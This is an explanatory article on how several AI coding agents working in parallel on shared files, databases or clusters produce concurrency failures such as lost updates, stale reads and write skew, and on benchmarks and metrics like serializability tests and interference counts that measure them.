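# Measuring the failures that appear only when several AI agents edit shared state at once

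## How several agents come to edit the same state

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and query databases. Developers now often set several agents to work at the same time on one codebase, database or cluster of servers. Each agent can do its own task correctly while the combined result is wrong, because one agent erased another's work or relied on an outdated version. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal these failures. Shared state is anything that more than one agent can both read and change, including source files, database rows and directories for temporary files.

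Human programmers have long had the same problem when their work overlaps. In *AI agent collisions*, Hall (2026) attributes the difference between agents and people to speed, because two agents can begin overlapping work within seconds of each other and finish competing versions before a person has looked at either.

### Reading, generating, writing

An agent works in a cycle. It calls a tool to read something, and the result goes into its context, the running text the model receives as input. The model then generates more text, usually reasoning followed by the next tool call. The surrounding software carries out each call, and eventually one of them is a write.

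In *CoAgent*, a paper on coordinating agents that share state, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's context only grows, and a value that enters it stays there unchanged. If an agent reads a setting and another agent then changes it, the first agent keeps using the old value until it rereads the setting or a message announces the change. An action based on such an outdated value is a stale read.

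Ordinary programs can also make stale reads, but they have little time to do so. A database transaction, a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit, typically takes milliseconds. An agent's equivalent takes seconds to minutes, as Lyu and colleagues note, and the model spends most of that time generating text. Suppose other agents write to a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. If a program reads the file and writes back two milliseconds later, another agent will have written to it in between about once in 300,000 attempts. If an agent takes two minutes, this will happen almost one time in five.

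Agents also search whole repositories and list everything on a cluster before they change a single object, and the more an agent has read, the more of it can go out of date. Much of this is harmless. For example, another agent may append a line to a log file that the first agent scanned but doesn't rely on in its plan. Not every overlap between one agent's reads and another's writes is therefore a failure.

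### A counter that loses an update

A race condition is a flaw whose effect depends on the order in which several agents' reads and writes occur. Programmers call one such order an interleaving. The standard example is a counter stored in a file, which starts at 100. Agent A must add 5 and agent B must add 50, so the counter should end at 155.

| Step | Event | Number in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads 100 | 100 |
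| 2 | Agent B reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Agent A works out 100 + 5 and writes 105 | 105 |
| 4 | Agent B works out 100 + 50 and writes 150 | 150 |

This is a lost update, because agent B has overwritten a change it never read. If steps 3 and 4 happen in the reverse order, the file ends at 105 instead. Two agents with one read and one write each can interleave in six ways. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the result is 155. In the other four, both agents read before either writes, and the result is 105 or 150, depending on which agent writes last.

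A reviewer who read either agent's log alone would find no error, since 105 is the right sum for an agent that read 100. The error shows only when the two logs are read together, because running the tasks one at a time, in either order, could not have produced the final value. Database researchers call this test serializability.

If both agents had told a database to add to its current number, the result would have been 155 whichever went first, because the database reads and writes in a single step. An agent that rewrites a whole text file based on what it read two minutes earlier has no equivalent instruction.

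### What a merge checks

Software teams manage simultaneous edits with version control, usually Git. A repository holds a project's files and their recorded history. Each entry in that history is a commit, and a branch is a line of commits that can grow without affecting the others. Teams treat one branch, usually called main, as the official version. An agent's patch is the set of changes it makes.

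Git combines two branches with a three-way merge, which compares the two changed versions with the last version they had in common. Where only one side changed some lines, Git takes that side's lines. Where both sides changed the same or adjacent lines in different ways, Git stops and reports a textual conflict, which a person or an agent must resolve. If there is no textual conflict, the merge is clean.

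Take a shop's program, which starts out like this:

```python
def price(item):
    return item.cents

def total(items):
    return sum(price(i) for i in items)
```

Agent A has the task of expressing prices in dollars, and changes the second line to `return item.cents / 100`. Agent B, working from the original, has the task of making shipping free for orders of at least $50. `total` returns cents in the version that B read, so B adds this at the bottom:

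```python
def ships_free(items):
    return total(items) >= 5000
```

Git merges the two edits cleanly because several untouched lines lie between them. The merged program gives free shipping only on orders of $5,000 or more. This is a semantic conflict, in which the patches merge without error but the program behaves wrongly. If B had instead changed the second line, say to subtract a discount, Git would have reported a textual conflict and someone would have had to look at it.

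As Hall puts it, "A clean merge only proves Git could combine the files." A test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones, can catch errors that Git doesn't detect. Agent A's test checks that an item of 250 cents costs 2.5 dollars, and it passes. Agent B's test checks that an order of 6,000 cents ships free, and it passes in B's copy. On the merged code B's test fails, because 60 is less than 5,000, but someone has to rerun it after the merge to find out. B also might not have written that test.

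Having another language model review the merged code is a limited safeguard. Lyu and colleagues argue that the reviewer would have only the merged code to work from, and usually could not tell what each agent had been trying to do.

### One shared directory

The simplest arrangement puts all the agents in the same working directory, the project's folder. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes how agents then overwrite files that others are editing, tests fail for reasons unrelated to the feature being developed, and agents compete for Git's index, the list of changes waiting for the next commit. The test failures make it harder to measure an agent's work. If agent A runs the test suite while agent B is halfway through an edit, the results reflect a mixture of changes that neither agent intended. A's tests can also pass only because of code that B has not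 committed and may later delete.

Several products work this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature in which one session leads a team of others. Anthropic states in its overview of parallel work that team members do not get separate copies of the files. In *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, it warns that "two teammates editing the same file leads to overwrites" and recommends giving each agent a different set of files. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of 14 people who run coding agents in parallel, 11 similarly divided code and tasks so that the agents would not touch each other's output.

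Dividing the files among agents prevents lost updates in them but not stale reads, because, as Lyu and colleagues stress, the division restricts only what agents write. Even if `ships_free` were in a separate file that only agent B may edit, the shop would still charge for shipping on a $60 order.

Agents can also share a directory by using locks. An agent claims the resource it needs, and the others wait until the claim lapses. In *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees*, the developer rulestack (2026) reports running 79 agents in a single directory over two hours in November, with two locks to queue the writes that could collide. For tasks that touch the same files, Anthropic recommends in a course for engineers that a single session do them one after another, which is safe but gives up the speed of working in parallel.

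### Separate copies, merged later

The more common advice in 2026 is to give each agent its own copy. Git supports this with worktrees, which are additional working directories attached to the same repository, each with its own files, branch and index. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system in which a manager agent splits up the job and creates a worktree for each of several engineer agents. Each engineer edits, runs the relevant tests and commits. The manager then tries to merge the commit into the main branch. If Git reports a textual conflict, the engineer who caused it must fetch the latest version, repair the conflict and submit again.

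When each agent has its own worktree, no agent can accidentally overwrite a file that another is editing, but stale reads are routine. Each agent works from the project as it stood when its branch began, and doesn't see changes merged since then until it fetches the newer version. Collisions therefore occur during merging instead of editing, and Git examines only lines when it merges.

A worktree also separates less than it appears to. According to Git's manual, a new worktree shares everything with the repository except a few files, such as the index. Git does not separate anything outside the repository. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* mentions ports (the numbered addresses at which programs on one machine receive connections), databases and external services. If two agents each start the shop's web server on port 3000, the second server may fail to start, and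 the second agent's tests may then query the first agent's server. If both test suites begin by emptying the same development database, each can delete the other's test data halfway through. Hall adds shared caches and generated files, since two agents can each pass their tests and then regenerate the same code from different versions of a database schema.

A separate directory does not fully isolate an agent either. Anthropic explains in its worktree documentation that Claude Code blocks an isolated agent from using its editing tools on the main copy or running Git there, but does not track which files a shell command writes, so an ordinary copy command can still change the main copy. *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) relays a user's complaint from March that an agent left its worktree, ran a Git command that resets all files in the main directory,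 and wiped out about two days of uncommitted work. A single user's report does not show how often this happens.

Containers isolate agents further by giving each one its own processes, files and network, and therefore its own ports and temporary directory. Agents in separate containers still share state if someone connects them to the same database or to the same folder on the host machine, which people often do because the agents need the data.

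### Systems that nobody can copy

Some state has only one instance, such as a production database holding a company's orders or a Kubernetes cluster handling live traffic. (Kubernetes is software that runs and manages programs across many servers.) Lyu and colleagues observe that an agent cannot work on such a system in a private draft. A command has to run on the real cluster to have any effect, and the agent needs to see that effect before it can choose its next step.

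When agents write directly to shared state, there is no merge step in which a tool compares two versions. A write takes effect as soon as it executes, other agents may act on it immediately, and undoing it later does not undo what they did in the meantime. Version control does not help with these collisions, and they leave no conflict reports to count.

### How common this has become

Parallel agents are a standard feature of coding products. Claude Code has a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 agents, each in its own worktree. OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation for its coding agent Codex recommends parallel agents for tasks that mostly read, such as exploration and triage, and urges more care with tasks that write, because agents editing code at the same time can create conflicts. According to newer OpenAI documentation, at the Ultra setting the model can delegate work without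 being asked. The agents may also belong to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) points to a food-delivery tool through which several people's agents can add items to one group order.

AI developers' own large experiments give the most detailed accounts of collisions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes 16 agents writing a compiler. Each worked in its own container on its own copy of the repository and claimed tasks by writing lock files. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. This arrangement failed when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have. Carlini got them moving again by compiling most of the kernel with an established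 compiler and leaving each agent a different random portion, so that they had different bugs to find.

In November Anthropic scaled up to 1,000 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how the team produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine and Git branch, and all of them submitted work to a shared main branch. They also shared a database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The agents had separate machines because, when 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart after memory, disk space or processor time ran out. In an earlier attempt at the same theorem, the agents failed because they lost track of the state of the project.

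Martin and colleagues chose a database partly because its transactions can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. Transactions can stop two agents from claiming the same task, but they cannot prevent a note from becoming out of date. Mathematics also suits parallel work because the proof language lets a computer check every step and reject pieces that do not fit together, whereas most software has no checker that strong.

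In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published by the code editor company Cursor, Lin compares two versions of the company's system for running large groups of agents. Both versions were given the task of rebuilding the database program SQLite, using the same model, Grok 4.5. The old version accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, before the company paused it. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of them. Lin found that the coding agents were bad at resolving conflicts and either overwrote the other change or abandoned their own. The new version, which among other changes hands each conflict to a neutral agent and breaks up files that grow too large, had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

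It is hard to tell from the conflict totals how much safer each commit became, because the old version made commits at roughly 70 times the pace of the new one. The old version made 68,000 commits, with about one conflict per commit. If the new version kept up its pace for the full four hours, it made some 1,900 commits, so fewer than a thousand conflicts could still mean one for every two commits. The totals also count only merge conflicts, the collisions that a version-control tool can detect, so they would not include an error like the one in the shop's shipping rule.

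## Failures that no one-at-a-time order could produce

Measuring failures that Git doesn't report requires a definition that doesn't depend on merge conflicts. Serializability, the test that the counter failed, provides one. A failure counts as a concurrency failure if it happened in a parallel run and could not have happened in any serial order, meaning any order in which the same agents run one at a time.

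As Lyu and colleagues state the test for agents, there must be a single serial order in which every agent would have read exactly what it did read and every object would have ended up as it did. This need not be the order in which the agents started or finished. Two agents have two possible orders, five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

### The precedence graph

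A shortcut is to look only at the objects that more than one agent touched. These restrict the possible serial orders in three ways.

- **Read-from:** agent B reads a value that agent A wrote. A must come first, or B could not have seen it.
- **Write-order:** both agents write the same object. The agent that wrote first must come first, or the wrong value would survive.
- **Antidependency:** agent A reads an object and agent B changes it afterwards. A must come first, because A saw the object as it was before B's change.

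A precedence graph has a point for each agent and an arrow for each of these dependencies, running from the agent that must come first to the other. If the arrows don't form a loop, some order of the agents satisfies every arrow, and running them one at a time in that order gives the same result. If the arrows do form a loop, or cycle, no such order exists. The graph for the counter that should have reached 155 has a cycle. Agent A read 100 before agent B wrote, so A must come before B, but B also read 100 before A wrote, so B must come before A.

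When there is a cycle, an equivalent serial order is no longer guaranteed, but one may still exist. Suppose agent A reads a status file, agent B overwrites the file without reading it, A overwrites it, and then agent C overwrites it. A's read puts A before B, while the order of the writes puts B before A, so there is a cycle. Yet running A, B and C in turn gives the same outcome, since A reads the original status and C's text remains at the end. Such exceptions occur only when an agent overwrites data without reading it first.

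It is harder to define what counts as a read for agents. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording everything an agent observes through its tool calls and task description, including searches that find nothing. If an agent searches for uses of a function and finds none, that result counts as a read, and another agent can make it untrue by adding a use.

### The canary on the wrong image

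Lyu and colleagues measured a failure of this kind on a live Kubernetes cluster. A Kubernetes deployment specifies which packaged program (an "image") to run and how many copies of it. A faulty update had left three deployments, named geo, profile and reservation, on a bad image. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of geo, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of live traffic. B was told to read geo's current image and create a deployment called geo-canary with the same image and, for now, no running copies.

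| Seconds | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update takes effect | Three deployments have the bad image |
| Before 4.5 | A lists all deployments | A plans to repair those three |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | B has the bad image in its context |
| 6.1 | B creates geo-canary | A fourth deployment has the bad image |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three on its list | Only geo-canary still has the bad image |

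Both agents reported success. No alarm fired, because the canary would not run until the next release window, when it would start serving real users from the bad image.

Neither serial order produces this result. If A goes first, it repairs geo, and B then copies the correct image. If B goes first, it creates a canary with the bad image, but A then lists four faulty deployments and repairs them all. The precedence graph also rules out both orders because it contains a cycle. B must come before A because B read geo's image before A changed it, but A must come before B because A listed the deployments before B added one.

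Both arrows are antidependencies. The agents never wrote to the same object, since agent A changed existing deployments and agent B only created a new one. Dividing the deployments between them would therefore not have prevented any step of the failure.

The case shows that such failures can happen, but not how often, because Lyu and colleagues wrote B's task to collide with A's. A's task comes from AIOpsLab, a set of cloud-repair problems from Microsoft Research in which no two tasks compete for the same object. Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every read was accurate when the agent made it. This goes a little too far, since A's closing check listed the new canary and A decided that it was outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. But if B had created the canary just after that check, even a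 suspicious agent would not have seen it.

### Lost updates, stale reads and skews

Database researchers have named the most common of these failures. Berenson and colleagues catalogued many of them in a 1995 critique of the SQL standard, and Adya later defined them more generally as patterns in a history of reads and writes.

The counter was an example of a lost update. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure with coding agents, where one agent speeds up a function in a file while another fixes a bug in a different function. Both start from the same copy of the file and write back the whole file, so the second write deletes the first agent's work.

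To illustrate stale reads, Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls one named `f_A`. Meanwhile, a second agent renames that function to `func_A`, and the finished code calls a function that no longer exists. They regard this as a classic concurrency failure, but whether it is one depends on whether the second agent looked for callers before renaming the function. If it did, it found none only because the first agent had not finished. In a serial run it would have found the call and updated it, so the failure is due to concurrency. If it never looked, running the agents one after the other would break the code in the same way, and the fault is careless renaming. A stale read establishes only one dependency between the agents, and a cycle requires a second dependency in the opposite direction.

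Read skew occurs when an agent reads one of two related things before another agent changes both, and reads the other afterward. Suppose a server and its client both use a field called `user`, and agent B renames it to `account` in both places. If agent A reads the server's code before the change and the client's code after it, A sees a mismatch that never existed and may try to repair it.

In a write skew, two agents each read something that the other then changes, and they write in different places. Mraz and colleagues give an example based on Django, a framework for building websites. A refactoring agent finds no references to an attribute called `providing_args` and deletes its definition. At the same time, a debugging agent sees the definition and adds a reference to it. Because they edit different files, Git merges the patches cleanly, and the merged program refers to an attribute that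 is no longer defined. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes write skew as breaking a rule that no participant, going by its own view, could have broken alone.

The canary failure follows the same pattern. It also involves a phantom, the database term for an item that would have matched a search but appears only after the search has run.

### What each database setting lets through

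Databases let developers choose an isolation level, which limits how much simultaneous transactions can affect one another. In *TOKI*, a paper on agents' long-term memory, Wang (2026) tested three levels in the PostgreSQL database. At read committed, the default, each query sees the changes that other transactions have committed by then. At repeatable read, a transaction works from a single snapshot of the data. At serializable, the database aborts transactions where necessary to keep the result equivalent to some one-at-a-time order. Wang ran each combination 30 times with at least two transactions overlapping. The table gives the share of runs in which the anomaly occurred.

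| Anomaly | Read committed | Repeatable read | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost update | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Read skew | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Write skew | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Phantom | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The results are all or nothing because Wang arranged the transactions to collide. They show which anomalies each level permits but don't measure how often those anomalies occur in normal use. To prevent lost updates, the database aborted every writer but one. In the largest test, it aborted 15 of 16 writers, and throughput fell from about 45 completed transactions per second at read committed to about 3 at either of the stricter levels.

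The middle column is the most useful for coding agents because a Git worktree works much like a snapshot, and Git's check for textual conflicts prevents lost updates. Lyu and colleagues instead compare separate copies that are merged later to the weaker read committed level. Both levels allow write skew. The shop's shipping rule would be an example if agent A had looked for code that relied on prices in cents and found none.

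Setting a shared database to serializable doesn't solve the problem for agents either, because the guarantee covers only what happens inside a single transaction. If an agent runs a query, generates text for two minutes and then sends an update, the query and the update will usually be separate transactions. The database then can't detect that the update depended on the query.

### What agents add to the list

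*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) proposes four anomalies specific to agents. Khan models each operation as a read, a period of generation and a write, and defines each anomaly as a precise condition on the resulting log. A model checker, which explores the possible runs of a small system, found a short example of each anomaly.

**Stale generation** occurs when an agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then writes based on the old value. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user, acting through another agent, moves the trip to 21 June, but the first agent still books the flight for 14 June.

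**Phantom tool** is the same problem with the list of tools an agent can call. The agent picks a tool from the list, and the tool disappears before the agent finishes generating the call.

A **causal cascade** begins when the system undoes one operation but not a second operation that had already used its result. The second operation then depends on a result that the system treats as never having existed.

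In **tool-effect reordering**, an agent issues two or more writes in one order and the surrounding software carries them out in another. Khan produced this failure in LangGraph, a framework for building agents.

Khan calls the anomalies "structural analogues" of known ones and claims no new theory of concurrency. Database recovery, for instance, has long dealt with cascades of undone transactions, and distributed databases have long had to make several writes take effect together. According to Khan, the setting differs in three ways. Generation has no upper time limit, and while it lasts nothing locks the values the agent has read or rechecks them with little overhead. The list of tools is shared state that standard database theory doesn't model. Some effects, such as payments and emails, are also irreversible, so a system can't recover from errors by undoing them.

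Some of the four anomalies can produce results that a one-at-a-time order could also produce. Tool-effect reordering needs only one agent, as Khan's smallest example shows, so it becomes a failure between agents only if another agent acts on the state partway through. Stale generation includes some serializable runs. If the flight agent had finished before the user changed the date, the ticket would still have been for 14 June and the trip record would still have ended up at 21 June, unless changing the date involves checking for existing bookings. Khan's condition is stricter than serializability because it requires that what an agent read is still current when the agent writes. A traveller would probably prefer the stricter rule, but a study that counts stale generations will report more failures than one that counts non-serializable runs.

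### When agents don't repeat themselves

The definition depends on what a serial order could have produced, which is simple to determine for a program that always does the same thing. But an agent given the same task twice may write different code. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how a small difference in the tokens a model samples, the pieces of text it generates one at a time, can change a tool call, a code edit or the agent's later state. Because rerunning two agents in turn may not produce identical files, a concurrent result has to be compared with everything that serial runs might produce.

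Lyu and colleagues deal with this by checking conditions instead of comparing files. For the canary, the condition is that it ends up fully configured and on the correct image, which both serial orders achieve however the agents do the work. To handle unpredictability, *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* includes the agents' turn order in an "oracle trace" and proves that its rules hold for every possible trace.

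A precedence graph avoids much of the difficulty because it uses only the reads and writes from one run. But it can't show whether an agent would have acted differently with the current value, which can depend on the agent's role. Khan estimated how often a flagged stale value changed the agent's decision, and the estimates ranged from 0% for an agent that worked independently of the value to 100% for one whose job was to assess it.

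Drawing conclusions from one run is also risky because agents' output varies. If agents working one at a time sometimes leave the canary on the bad image, a single bad result from a parallel run could be an ordinary mistake. Attributing it to concurrency requires failure rates for both sequential and parallel runs. Lyu and colleagues ran each pair of tasks ten times each way.

### When taking turns also fails

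A serializable run can still go wrong. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one agent sets x to half of y and another sets y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8, one order ends with x at 4 and y at 2, and the other with x at 2 and y at 4. If both agents read before either writes, both numbers end at 4, which neither order produces. A serializability test rejects that third result but accepts the first two, even if the user wanted only one of them. If one agent must back up a database and another must delete it, deleting it first is also a valid serial order, even though the backup agent then has nothing to copy.

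For this reason, Lyu and colleagues require the tasks to be well posed, meaning that every serial order gives each agent a state in which it can do its job. If some order does not, they call the failure one of specification instead of concurrency. Whoever assigned the tasks should have made the deletion conditional on the backup.

Mraz and colleagues describe a less obvious case, again involving `providing_args`. One agent deletes the attribute and finishes. A second agent starts only then, as planned, but its part of the code still uses the attribute, and the final tests fail. The researchers count this as a violation resembling a stale read, but note that the second agent's timing didn't cause it. By the one-at-a-time test it isn't a concurrency failure, because the two agents took turns. However, when the researchers ran this refactoring job as an experiment, it succeeded without errors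 if all the subtasks were done strictly one at a time. Running some of them in parallel, while still respecting the planned order, took about 40% less time but introduced errors. At least some of those failures therefore depended on overlap.

Mraz and colleagues say serializability doesn't suit multi-agent systems, because agents run for a long time and start other agents. Lyu and colleagues consider it the ideal, but apply it only to agents working as equals, not to an agent's subagents. Much of this disagreement is about whether software should enforce serializability while agents run, which could keep them waiting. Using it afterwards to sort failures doesn't delay them. Subagents are still a problem, though, because a parent agent that waits for its subagent's report can't run entirely before or entirely after the subagent.

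Poor division of labour is easier to classify. In two of the four coding tasks that Mraz and colleagues tried, the description gave too little information about where the fault was or how the parts of the repair depended on one another. Every planning agent produced a defective plan for these tasks, and the plans failed even when the agents worked in sequence. Running agents in parallel on such a plan may add more failures, but the original failures did not come from shared state.

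This distinction affects how to interpret general statistics on multi-agent systems. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted failures found in the logs of such systems into a taxonomy that is now often cited. More than a third fell under "inter-agent misalignment", which Lyu and colleagues say includes agents acting on the same resource without knowing about each other. Yang and colleagues put the share at 36.9% and attribute it to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan, however, says the taxonomy documents a different class of failure, such as agents repeating steps or acting against their own reasoning, and that concurrency failures are largely absent from it.

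Khan's reading is safer. Agents that take strict turns can still misunderstand or ignore one another, so a label like misalignment doesn't show that the failure required overlap. Showing that would require running the same tasks with the agents acting one at a time and seeing which failures disappeared. Yang and colleagues matched categories to causes without doing this, so the 36.9% is not an estimate of how often concurrency causes failures. They say that current evaluations "cannot distinguish capability failures from concurrency failures". Khan adds that concurrency failures rarely appear in such taxonomies because the benchmarks seldom make agents compete for shared state.

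## What tests of one agent at a time miss, and how to measure it

The usual way to test a coding agent comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task began as an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a developer had already resolved with a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project). The agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and produces a patch. A program then applies the patch to that same old version and runs tests. At least one test fails before the fix and passes with the developer's own solution. The other tests, typically about 50, check that existing features still work. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the official grading service runs every patch on a fixed snapshot in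 a container and fails the whole task if any test fails.

This design makes results repeatable, but it also removes the conditions under which agents collide. Nobody else writes to the repository while the agent works, so nothing the agent has read can go out of date and no updates are lost. The tests cover the agent's own task and existing functions, but not what another agent is adding at the same time. After grading, nobody merges the patch with other work. Both agents in the shop example would get full marks, even though their merged program charges shipping on a $60 order.

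Large software companies test changes written by people in combination before merging them. *CI at Scale* (2025) describes Uber's system, which handles tens of thousands of changes a month from more than 4,000 engineers, and mentions similar systems from GitHub and GitLab. Uber's system puts changes in a queue and tests each one on top of those ahead of it before adding it to the main branch (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani et al., *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, 2019). SWE-bench scoring has no equivalent step.

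### Why a low joint score proves little

An obvious remedy is to give two agents a task each, merge their patches and run both sets of tests. But the share of runs in which both succeed will be lower than either agent's own success rate even if the agents never interfere with each other. Suppose each agent completes its task 70% of the time, independently of the other. Both then succeed in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs, and the drop from 70% to 49% would be just as large if they worked on unrelated projects. Ten such agents would all succeed in less than 3% of runs. Even if each agent were 95% reliable, all ten would succeed in only about 60% of runs.

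A joint score therefore needs to be compared with the same patches' separate scores. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) published both in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In one experiment, they gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 separate requests that required changes to the same code, without telling either about the other. Over 50 pairs of tasks, one agent's patch passed its own tests 68% of the time and the other's 92%. If those results were independent, both patches would pass in 63% of pairs, but the combined code passed in 16%.

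We can calculate how often both patches passed without assuming that the agents fail independently, which may be false because both agents may fail on a confusing codebase. At least one patch passed when tested alone in 98% of the pairs, so both passed in 68 + 92 − 98 = 62%. In at least 46% of the pairs, two patches that worked separately did not work together. When the agents could run their own tests as they worked, both patches passed when tested alone in 98% of the pairs, but the combination passed in only 38%.

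As Mediratta and colleagues point out, these figures don't show how often agents collide in ordinary work, because the study selected tasks whose separate solutions could not simply be merged. Across all its experiments with parallel agents on these tasks, Git reported a textual conflict in 98% of the cases where both patches worked alone but not together, so most of the collisions were visible. Results from *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build different features of one project, require the same caution.

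Even a joint score of zero doesn't show why the agents failed. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), eight agents each handled one step of a calculation, and the group failed in all ten runs. The problem each time was whether to round at every step or once at the end, which no agent was responsible for deciding. Telling the agents about each other's edits sooner might not have settled the question.

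### The same patches and the same tests

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) introduces STALE, a benchmark designed to isolate the failures that come from combining patches. In a blind run, two agents start from the same version of a project, and neither sees the other's changes. The researchers save both patches, then run the tests for both tasks on the project with agent A's patch alone, with agent B's patch alone and with the two merged.

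The merged version contains exactly the patches that the researchers tested separately, so a new failure can't come from an agent writing different code on a second attempt.

Let F(A) be the set of tests that fail with A's patch alone, F(B) the set that fail with B's patch alone, and F(A+B) the set that fail with both. The interference count is

```
Δ = | F(A+B) \ ( F(A) ∪ F(B) ) |
```

It is the number of tests that pass with each patch alone but fail with the patches combined. Xia and colleagues also record whether there are any such tests, because several failures may have the same cause.

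Their introductory example is a service that looks up prices in a database. Agent A speeds it up with a cache that keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup. A also changes the existing update function to delete the cached copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Git merges the patches without a conflict, and the merged program does the following:

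| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | none | |
| Look up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| Look up the price again | 80 | 100 | 100, but should be 80 |

With B's patch alone, there is no cache, so the second lookup returns 80. With A's patch alone, every update goes through the function that clears the cache. The error occurs only when both patches are applied, because A introduced a rule that every price update must clear the cache, and B wrote a new kind of update without knowing the rule.

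### Which tests can count

The formula doesn't fully handle this example because, applied literally, it excludes any test that calls the bulk update. Such a test fails with A's patch alone, where the function doesn't exist, so it belongs to F(A). The same thing happens with almost any test of a new feature.

The formula works as intended when the tested behaviour existed before either patch, as it did in earlier research on human programmers. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real project. A text-cleaning function removes extra spaces twice, once directly and once through another function. Two developers notice the redundancy, and each deletes a different call. A test for extra spaces passes on the original program and with either change alone. After the merge, no call is left and the test fails, so the interference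 count is 1. This is also a concurrency failure in the strict sense, because a developer who started after the other finished would have found only one call and no redundancy.

To include new features, a grader could require a new feature's test to pass with the patch that adds it, and tests of older behaviour to pass with each patch alone. This rule still leaves out features that need both patches to work. Mediratta and colleagues also used tasks of this kind, in which one agent wrote code that produced data and the other wrote code that used it. The test for the whole feature fails with either patch alone, so there is no earlier success to compare with. An interference count would therefore miss the 53% of failures on these tasks in which the patches merged cleanly but disagreed about a name, a function's arguments or the form of the data.

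### Missing information or incompatible tasks

A positive interference count shows that two patches don't fit together, but not whether better-informed agents could have made them fit. Suppose one agent's task is to round prices up to the nearest dollar and another's is to round them down. The patches will interfere, and sharing information won't help the agents, because no program can do both. *SWE-sweep* (2026) treats two tests as conflicting only if they require mutually exclusive results for the same operation under the same conditions, so changes that are merely difficult to combine don't count.

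Xia and colleagues therefore add an informed run, in which agent B starts after agent A has finished and can see A's change. If the blind run fails and the informed run passes, the tasks are compatible and B was missing information. In the price service, an informed agent B would see the cache and could clear it after a bulk update. The difference between the two runs estimates how many failures the agents could avoid by coordinating if they had complete information, which they normally wouldn't have while both were still working.

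A failed informed run is harder to interpret. The tasks may be incompatible, or B may have misread A's code or made some other mistake. One way to check for incompatibility is to write a solution that satisfies both tasks, as Mediratta and colleagues did for every pair in which the agents had to change the same code. Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished work raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 16% to 54%. Because joint solutions existed, incompatible tasks could not explain the remaining failures. A single agent that had both tasks and could run the tests succeeded 98% of the time.

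The order of the agents can also matter. For six other combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate was 60% in one order and 46% in the other. An informed run in only one order may therefore overstate or understate how much information would help.

### Changes planted to cause failures

STALE has three sets of tasks. The synthetic tasks use a copy of Django with four small helper functions added (functions that other code calls for a routine job). While an agent writes new functions that use all four helpers, a script changes between zero and four of the helpers by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing the type of value they return.

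With renamed helpers and new arguments, the blind agent's code failed one test for each changed helper after the merge in every run. Informed agents had no failures. When the script changed the type of value a helper returned, even informed agents averaged 0.13 failures per run.

Xia and colleagues then gave blind agents a message instead of the finished code. The message used about 130 tokens, roughly a paragraph, to describe the script's change, including any new names, arguments or return types. The average interference count fell 98%, from 2.50 to 0.04. The count would be 2.50, the average of one, two, three and four, if every changed helper caused a failure, and it does not measure how often agents run into such changes. A short description was nearly always enough in this task, which left the agent little choice about how to write the code.

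The constructed tasks apply the same three kinds of change to 12 existing Django helper functions. For example, `phone2numeric` turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The script renames it while an agent has to write a new function that strips spaces and hyphens from a number and then calls the helper. The agent's code uses the old name, passes its tests and merges cleanly, but the merged program stops with an error because the old name no longer exists.

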